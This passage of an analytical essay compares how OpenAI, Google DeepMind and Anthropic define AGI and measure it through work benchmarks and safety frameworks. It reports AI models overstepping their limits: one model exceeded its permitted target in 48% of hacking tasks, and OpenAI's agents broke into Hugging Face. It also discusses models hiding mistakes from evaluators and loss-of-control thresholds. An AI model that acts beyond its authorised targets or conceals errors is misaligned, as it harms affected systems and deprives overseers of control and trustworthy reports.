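On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own agreement still stood. The statement did not include the contractual definition of AGI, but according to OpenAI (2026), the definition and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI remained the same. A declaration of AGI would therefore have had the same effects as in October, and OpenAI would still have gained the most from an early one.

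### AGI disappears from the published terms

Two months later, the companies changed the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its revenue share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would now have a cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

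Willison concluded from the wording about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and Field reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. The published terms support them. An AGI declaration would no longer change a payment or a licence, so neither company would gain under those terms from making it early or late. The terms also gave nobody the job of verifying a declaration. Microsoft no longer had to worry that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's revenue share by declaring AGI. OpenAI got a cap on what it owed and could offer its products more widely without first claiming AGI.

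The April announcement also omitted the "appropriate safety guardrails" for post-AGI models. It was only a summary, so the full contract may still contain them. If it does, the companies must either have a way to decide which models the guardrails cover or have extended them to all models. Either arrangement would matter more for safety than the old revenue-share deadline, but neither company has published one.

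The end of the clause made it less risky for OpenAI to talk about AGI. When Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026, he could add that AGI no longer triggered a contract clause. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have started a dispute with its largest investor over exclusive rights and revenue, even if the model had passed every safety test.

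## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: testing AI on paid work

The charter and the Microsoft contract both defined AGI by paid work, but neither included a way to measure how much paid work a model can do. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, which measures this for office work. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. A month later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, published the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. The best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals almost half the time, while the best one on the Remote Labor Index successfully completed one project in 40.

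### How GDPval works

To choose the jobs for *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing and finance. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. They used GPT-4o to label the tasks in a US government database of occupations as digital or not, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year and include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives.

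People from these occupations wrote the tasks based on work they had done. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other professionals reviewed each task, five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these for its published comparison. A professional needs about seven hours to complete a task.

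To score a model, OpenAI shows another expert in the same occupation the request and the two finished pieces of work, one from the model and one from the professional, without saying which is which. The expert ranks them, which takes more than an hour, and the model gets a win, a tie or a loss. In the first round each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The main score is

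(wins + ties) ÷ all comparisons

A model that won 30 comparisons out of 100, tied 20 and lost 50 would therefore score 50%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard also gives a rate that counts only wins. The difference matters because the charter requires AI to outperform people, and a model that tied every comparison would score 100% on the main measure without doing so.

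The experts could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts judged style and layout as well as accuracy, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

### From under half to 85%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original comparison with 47.6%. It was especially good at formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI published these results even though they favored a competitor, which is a modest reason to trust the test.

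Scores then rose quickly. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

By July OpenAI had switched to GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for its next models, reports scores on it. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, three AI models take turns judging the work of two models at a time, and the results become Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's new models, had 1,748 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,760, so each would win about half of their comparisons. OpenAI's table has no human score, so it doesn't show how often either model would beat a professional.

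Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points. That isn't necessarily an improvement on July's scores, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the new version's scale by giving a DeepSeek model 1,600 points. OpenAI's most recent scores comparing models directly with people are from April.

### When the work goes badly wrong

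Patwardhan and colleagues also asked new experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's work. The experts rated almost half of it usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. They rated about 29% bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or advice that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings imply that no more than about 2% of all its work was catastrophic.

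That small share can undo the savings from using AI. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

C = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the expert's review, w the model's win rate and H the cost of doing the task by hand. For GPT-5, M was less than $1, R was $86, w was 0.39 and H was $361. That gives about $307, a saving of $54 per task. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of only 12.5%, the expert would have saved money by ignoring the model.

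The formula assumes that the expert catches every bad result. Suppose instead that 2% of results are catastrophic and the expert misses one in ten of them. One task in 500 would then end in disaster, while the savings on all 500 would total $27,000. A single wrong diagnosis could cost more than that. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. But professionals make such mistakes too, and the experts did not rate how bad the human work was.

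### Freelance projects

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work, then added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include animations, architectural plans, video games and product designs. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the version that a human professional produced. On average, the professionals took 28.9 hours per project and the work cost $633, although half the projects cost $200 or less. All but ten are private, to keep them out of models' training data.

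Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the human version and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which a majority finds the AI's version at least as good. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but agreeing is easy when nearly every attempt fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

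In October 2025, the AI agent Manus had the highest automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, at 2.5%. GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Many of the failures were basic, with about 18% of submissions containing corrupted files and 36% incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and a house could look different from one view to the next. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

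Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its score would have been half as high if the index had counted dollars instead of projects. The same weighting problem makes the charter's "most" ambiguous.

Thirteen months later, the results were very different. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model of that name an automation rate of 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

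### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, so differences between models cannot explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals from their own jobs | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Typical results | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, animations, audio, video, data analysis |
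| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| GPT-5's score | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best score when the test was published | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest score against people | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The kind of work probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which models already did fairly well. Freelance projects more often involve images, sound or 3D models, and the agents struggled to check such work and correct their mistakes. For example, a model might submit a floor plan without noticing that a wall is missing.

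Longer projects also give a model more chances to fail. If a project has 30 parts that all have to be right, a model that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole project only 4% of the time. At 97% per part, it succeeds 40% of the time. Real projects are less tidy, but the example shows how a fairly small gain in reliability could lift a score from almost zero to Fable 5.2's level. On GDPval, too, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer.

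Disagreement among the experts also pulls GDPval scores towards 50%. If the experts chose at random, even a very weak model would win about half its comparisons. Chance cannot raise scores much on the Remote Labor Index, because any evaluator would agree that a client would reject an empty file. A stricter pass mark explains less of the gap between the two benchmarks, because GDPval still counts usable work as a loss if the expert prefers the human version.

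Neither score is enough to show whether AI outperforms people at "most" work, as the charter's definition requires, though someone could cite GPT-5.5's 84.9% as evidence that it does, or Fable 5.2's 41.3% as evidence that it does not. GDPval omits manual labour, tasks that involve talking to other people, and tasks that use a company's own software. It chooses occupations by their wages but gives each the same number of tasks, so concierges count for as much as software developers. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork, contact with clients and some kinds of programming. *GDPval*, as presented at a machine learning conference (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), describes its contents more narrowly, as "knowledge-work tasks".

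The charter's other condition, that systems be "highly autonomous", is even harder to judge from these scores. Employees often have to find out what a job is before doing it, but GDPval gives the model the full background at the start and allows only one attempt. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. Neither test measures how long a model can work alone, which METR estimates separately.

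### Why OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval is the best place to look for a direct link between OpenAI's definition of AGI and what the company measures. The benchmark's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), begins with OpenAI's mission for AGI. OpenAI says it introduced GDPval because, as part of that mission, it wanted to communicate how AI can help people in the real world. This connects the benchmark to the mission, but a company can report how useful its products are without measuring how close it is to AGI.

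Tejal Patwardhan, the paper's first author, was more explicit in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), where she called testing models on real-world work "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". GDPval's subject, economically valuable tasks, also comes almost word for word from the charter.

The GDPval paper's introduction does not mention AGI and gives another reason for the test. Economists usually study AI's effects through adoption and growth, but electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing what models can do could give earlier warning of those effects. OpenAI also presented GDPval as the next step in a series of increasingly realistic tests, including one based on freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's older tests resembled exams or programming contests, which are weak evidence of whether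 a model can write a usable report.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason for GDPval, since companies that might buy its models want to know whether the models can do office work. Fortune described GDPval as one of several benchmarks of interest to business customers, and OpenAI invited its own customers to contribute to later rounds. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to try to raise its GDPval score, and the score rose. A test of paid work can therefore influence what a lab trains its models to do, whether the lab's aim is AGI or sales.

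Other organisations built or used similar tests without adopting OpenAI's definition of AGI. Dan Hendrycks, a senior author on the Remote Labor Index, also led the 2025 effort to define AGI by ten domains of mental ability, not by paid work. Anthropic publishes its scores on the Remote Labor Index, but according to Huxiu's article, the company defines AGI by the acceleration of research.

OpenAI's later behaviour also suggests that GDPval was never its official gauge of AGI. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no separate GDPval score in its professional-work table, even though Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" at the launch. The table includes GDPval only indirectly, through a combined index from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI may have dropped the score because models already matched or beat professionals so often that GDPval no longer distinguished well between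 models. But if OpenAI had treated GDPval as its test for AGI, it would have had strong reason to publish the score that day.

The charter's definition probably helped shape GDPval, but OpenAI had other motives and might have built the benchmark for commercial reasons alone. Patwardhan's remark supports the steering hypothesis for tests of progress, but it isn't evidence about whether the definition influenced OpenAI's tests for danger.

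### From tasks to jobs

Even a perfect score on either test would not mean anyone had lost a job, since employers would first have to use the model. Labs therefore also study what people do with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the use of its model Claude, and its September 2025 report examined how unevenly AI had spread across places and businesses. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns in real conversations while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI has studied how people use ChatGPT.

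Patwardhan and colleagues regard measures of AI use as lagging indicators. If AI can do a job but no employer has tried it, an index of use will show nothing. Even heavy use doesn't show how AI affects jobs. If 1,000 bookkeepers start using Claude every day, their employers might dismiss 300 of them, or keep them all and take on more clients. The record of conversations could look the same in both cases, so a researcher would also need data on employment and wages.

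OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 announcement that its internal use of AI agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, but cautioned that such figures don't by themselves measure research progress.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of how much AI lowers the cost of work, which they call "autoflation". They take the cheapest acceptable version of each project, whether a person or an AI made it, and calculate how far the total cost has fallen. If ten projects cost $100 each and an AI can do two of them for $5 each, the total falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19%. This is a closer measure of what freelancers might lose than a success rate, but it assumes that clients would switch to the AI and doesn't predict how much extra work they would commission at the lower price.

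### What the scores reveal about danger

These tests measure something that matters for safety. A rise in scores from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months gives freelancers and governments reason to prepare for sudden automation. It is also relevant to the danger that AI will concentrate power. But OpenAI's safety framework has no threshold for job losses, so a high score alone would not require the company to add safeguards.

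The scores largely leave out harm to other people because the standard is customer satisfaction. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI for 200 fake reviews. If the reviews were convincing, the owner would accept them even though they mislead diners, and an AI that refused would fail the project. GDPval's severity ratings do cover fraud and physical harm, but experts rated only work that had lost to a professional's, so any dangerous work that won was not rated for severity.

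Deception is difficult to detect for a similar reason. Evaluators judge the finished work, and those for the Remote Labor Index spend an average of 11 minutes on each assessment. A model that invents a figure gets a lower score only if an evaluator notices, and a plausible figure may escape notice. The score therefore can't be used to tell an honest model from one that hides its mistakes well.

Measuring the risk of misuse requires a different kind of test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The same model completed only 20.8% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, about half as many as Fable 5.2, so judging the two models by their freelance work would make GPT-6 Astra seem the less dangerous one.

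The two kinds of test also treat safeguards differently. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index with its safeguards on, which makes sense for measuring paid work because customers buy the model that way. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without the safeguards it uses in its products, because a safety team has to consider what an attacker could do after getting past them.

A model that does paid work well may still exceed its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points higher than GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA v2. But when OpenAI gave Sol difficult or impossible hacking tasks without its usual safeguards, the model went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases. Astra did so in none. OpenAI developed this evaluation because of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, not because of the charter's definition of AGI.

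## Google DeepMind: AGI as breadth of ability

Google DeepMind defines AGI by the range of mental tasks a system can do and how well it does them, whether or not anyone would pay for them. Under this definition, an accounting program that earned $100 billion would be no closer to AGI unless it could also follow a story, learn a new game and work out what a colleague was thinking. If definitions steer safety testing, DeepMind will probably look for different dangers than OpenAI does.

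### A grid of depth and breadth

DeepMind's approach comes from *Position*, a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) that is usually called "Levels of AGI". They compared nine existing definitions of AGI and proposed a grid with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

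| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
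| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is judged only against that of fluent writers. A general system qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. It may be much better or worse at the rest.

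Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched many earlier definitions, but they placed OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Virtuoso". They liked the charter's focus on what a system can do. Their main objection to its economic criterion was that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. They also objected that a system must be in use to produce economic value, while a definition of AGI should require only the ability. This second objection is weak because the charter's wording is also about ability.

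The grid also leaves "most" undefined, because Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or set a pass mark. They expected the mark to be very high, and they left it to others to build a benchmark. Aguilera Briones adds that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the lab whose systems they would rate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. A system that mastered 3 of 100 tasks would count as narrow, and so would one that mastered 30. They propose five degrees of generality. Lassiter and Bent explain that these depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

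### Autonomy as a separate choice

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, but Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision about how people use a system. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but a hospital could have a Virtuoso AGI and use it only to answer doctors' questions. Their second scale, which covers autonomy, has six levels and gives examples of the risks each level introduces.

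| Autonomy level | Who does the work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Those that already exist |
| 1. Tool | A person stays in control and automates minor parts | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when someone asks | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
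| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5. Agent | AI acts on its own | Misalignment, concentration of power |

They also linked risks to performance. Below the Expert level, they expected most harm to come from people misusing AI. They expected Expert AGI to disrupt employment, and the most extreme dangers, such as an AI that deceives its operators, to emerge mostly at the Virtuoso level and above.

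Events have not followed that order. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months before the company released GPT-6 Astra, and even that model completed only about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Models can evidently act against their developers' wishes long before they outperform 99% of skilled adults at most tasks.

Morris and colleagues warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter, for instance if it learned a lot of chemical engineering before it learned to reason about ethics. They leaned towards including tests of deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry in any future AGI benchmark. They also suggested adding test items matched to Anthropic's safety levels, to connect a system's place on the grid to specific risks and safeguards. If DeepMind had done this, its definition of AGI would have directly shaped its safety tests.

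### Ten abilities at 10% each

Two years later, researchers outside DeepMind proposed a way to score breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together.

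| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition. They describe it as a definition of human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they don't offer the score as a prediction of how many jobs AI will take over. Their list of abilities doesn't include programming, although programmers earn high wages and labs use AI heavily for code.

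Two systems can have the same total score but very different weaknesses. Suppose two systems both score 90%. The forgetful system has full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing long-term memories, while the even system has 9 out of 10 on everything. A pharmacy tries each as an assistant, and on Monday a customer mentions a penicillin allergy. On Tuesday the forgetful system recommends a penicillin, despite knowing more pharmacology, because nobody recorded the allergy and included it in the system's input. The even system occasionally gets a dose wrong, but it remembers the allergy.

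Hendrycks and colleagues publish all ten scores, so a careful reader would notice the zero. The forgetful system also couldn't pass for AGI, since that requires a total of 100%. But someone writing a headline or a regulation might use only the total, which would hide the zero.

### Repairing the total

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds objects that equal weights treat a slow system and one that can't retain anything as equally deficient. A slow system can still learn and build on what it has learned. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that are more central to intelligence, and would calculate each weight as

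w = λg + (1 − λ)s

where g is how closely the ability tracks general intelligence in people, s is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. Both g and s are shares that add up to 1 across the ten abilities.

Reynolds's sample weights make the problem in the pharmacy example worse, because they give memory storage only 7%, less than equal weighting does. The forgetful system's score would rise to 93%, while the even system's would stay at 90%. Human data may be a poor guide here because almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so we can learn little from their results about a mind that can't. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and wants labs to publish the equal-weight score as well.

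The other half of the remedy works better. Reynolds would test whether abilities last, using three measures:

- whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers add delays or take away its aids
- whether it retains what someone taught it in an earlier session, without outside help
- whether it makes fewer mistakes when it gets more attempts

The forgetful system would fail the second test outright. The first test would be less useful because it uses the correlation between a system's scores before and after the change. If the change halved every score, the correlation would still be perfect.

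A lab could also avoid the problem by requiring a minimum score on every ability or by not publishing a total score. In 2026, DeepMind chose not to publish a total.

### DeepMind's profiles

In March 2026 DeepMind proposed a way to fill the gap that Levels of AGI had left. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

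A lab would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using independently checked questions that the system had not seen. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the share of people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The forgetful system would have a very low score for memory, which would not be averaged with its other scores.

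*Levels of AGI* required a system to do well on most tasks, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat a serious weakness in any faculty as proof that a system lacks human generality. Most people would fail to beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would succeed, since (½)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. The real share is higher because people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others.

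The comparison group, however, is less demanding. Levels of AGI compared a system with people who had the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Suppose 20 people in a sample of 1,000 can program, and a system writes better code than 5 of them and all 980 non-programmers. It beats 98.5% of the sample but only a quarter of the programmers. The broad sample makes sense for attention or memory, but for a specialist skill it shows little about whether a system is close to the best experts, which safety teams often need to know.

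Good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) opened a public contest to build them. The new framework also has no equivalent of the old autonomy scale and its list of risks. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's tendencies and its performance in real use to separate evaluations.

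### Learning a game without the rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar, one of the abilities that ordinary exams measure badly. It puts the system into simple video games without explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to experiment, work out what its actions do and form a plan, and facts recalled from training help little. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

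A model's score can also depend on the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores showed. Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use, though they concede that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Reynolds is more suspicious of such aids, since a model may remember a customer only because a database gives it the customer's file, in which case the test has measured the database.

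Safety testing calls for a different conclusion, because an attacker won't care whether a model remembers a stolen password or reads it from a file. The forgetful system could fail every test of long-term learning and still carry out a month-long cyberattack by using a notes file. DeepMind's safety team therefore tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing power before testing them for dangerous abilities.

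### What triggers DeepMind's safeguards

Google DeepMind uses its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to decide which dangers to test for and how to respond to them. Version 3.1, from April 2026, covers four risk domains. In each, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Those abilities define a Critical Capability Level, DeepMind's term for a capability threshold.

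The April update added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. So far they exist in two domains.

| Domain | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with few or moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same kind of help, with a material risk of significant harm |
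| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| AI research and misalignment | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any Google team that improves AI | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that DeepMind can't rule out a serious loss of human control |

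Before first releasing a new frontier model, DeepMind runs tests based on these threats. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to leave time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind has to add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before release. In the domain of AI research and misalignment, the same requirements apply to risky uses inside Google, such as letting the model automate AI research.

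The tracked levels trigger a lighter version of this process. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI welcomes these levels because they prompt action earlier. But the researcher calls the definition of the stealth level vague, and can't tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. The researcher also finds that the framework relies heavily on Google's own judgement and doesn't explain who can block a release.

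None of these safeguards depends on an AGI level or a breadth score. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), DeepMind's announcement of the previous version, describes AGI as where the technology is heading but doesn't use it as a trigger. A model could be Competent, Expert or Virtuoso without triggering any safeguards, and an otherwise mediocre model would need them if it could help a novice make a nerve agent.

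When DeepMind updates a model, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether the new version needs a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A broad rise in ability can therefore lead to more testing, though it can't establish that a model has reached a critical level.

The framework's definition of a frontier model also requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. A program that could only design viruses might therefore fall outside the framework, however dangerous it was. Google says that other safety practices cover risks beyond the framework. The definition's wording probably draws more on the European Union's AI Act than on Levels of AGI, because it closely resembles the act's definition of a general-purpose AI model.

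### A poor match between definition and thresholds

Some of DeepMind's thresholds conflict with its own principles for defining AGI. The automation threshold is met if AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. This measures paid work and price, which is much closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than to a profile of ten faculties. The acceleration threshold requires that people have used a model to speed up AI progress, although Morris and colleagues had argued for judging AGI by its potential rather than its use. In both cases, DeepMind seems to have chosen the measure that suited the threat.

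Manipulation is better evidence for the steering hypothesis. DeepMind has a critical level for manipulation, while OpenAI's framework has no such category among its severe risks. A lab that counts social understanding as part of general intelligence might notice sooner that a model could exploit that understanding. But Flynn and colleagues attribute the manipulation level to DeepMind's research on how generative AI manipulates people. DeepMind added the level in September 2025, six months before it published the list of faculties that includes social cognition.

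The first version of DeepMind's safety framework, from May 2024, included autonomy as a risk domain, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Levels of AGI, which DeepMind had published six months earlier, left autonomy out of the definition of AGI, so DeepMind was testing for a danger that its definition didn't include. Version 3.1 no longer has a separate autonomy domain, but its stealth level covers some of the same risks.

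Version 3.1 appeared a month after the ten faculties, and none of them appears in its list of changes. The stealth level probably did not come from metacognition, because DeepMind had already been experimenting with thresholds for deceptive reasoning in earlier versions. The one-month gap also left very little time for a new theory of cognition to change the safety policy.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still organises its frontier safety assessments by danger: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It includes an assessment against the tracked levels and finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of the work. A profile of the model's cognitive faculties would not have shown whether it posed any of these dangers or accelerated AI research.

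### What breadth leaves out

A breadth score gives little weight to a narrow, dangerous skill. Hendrycks and colleagues assign all of science 2 points out of 100, and biology is only one part of it. If a model that already has full marks in science learns to design a more contagious virus, its score doesn't change, because the test covers what a well-educated adult knows, and very few well-educated adults can design viruses. The economic definition also misses this skill.

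A profile also describes only what a system can do, so two systems with identical profiles may behave very differently. Both might be able to spot an error in their own accounts, but one reports it and the other hides it. Burnell and colleagues say that a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values will strongly affect how safe it is, and that labs need separate tools to measure them. DeepMind's safety framework includes such tendencies in the risk assessment for a model that has reached the stealth level. The Gemini 4 Argon report also includes an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its task.

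The effects of AI also depend on how widely and how well people use it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in ability but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people didn't know how to write good prompts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to transform society, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. A system's cognitive profile would be the same whether it had ten users or a billion. Levels of AGI named mass job losses and the concentration of power as risks of more autonomous AI, but DeepMind's safety framework has no critical level for either.

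## Anthropic and METR: AI that can work alone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, usually uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. Its description of powerful AI includes the ability to work alone for long periods, whereas DeepMind treats autonomy as a choice about how people use a system. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure something close to that ability. If definitions steer safety testing, we would expect Anthropic's safety policy to concentrate on AI that acts by itself.

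### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He disliked the term AGI because he found it imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. Futurist Gerd's *Defining artificial general intelligence* quotes the start of his definition, a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". The model could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. A short summary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, says it could also act autonomously over long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies and work much faster than people.

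The comparison with Nobel Prize winners is a demanding test of breadth. To meet the autonomy requirement, the model must be able to finish a task lasting days or weeks as a good employee would, asking questions when necessary. Speed and the number of copies concern scale, which OpenAI's charter and DeepMind's grid both leave out. Amodei imagined millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at ten times human speed could do the work of ten million people, if the work could be easily divided among them.

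None of these properties is economic. A system could have all of them before anyone paid for its work, though someone probably would pay for it.

Anthropic gave the White House a similar description in March 2025, in its advice on a national AI plan. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the definition he had originally written to discuss AI's benefits, and wrote that this was the level of AI that raised "civilizational concerns" for him. Because he was now using the definition to discuss AI's dangers, a link between definition and safety testing is more plausible at Anthropic than at OpenAI, whose definition concerns paid work.

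Amodei also cited METR in a passage that the blogger skybrian quotes in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

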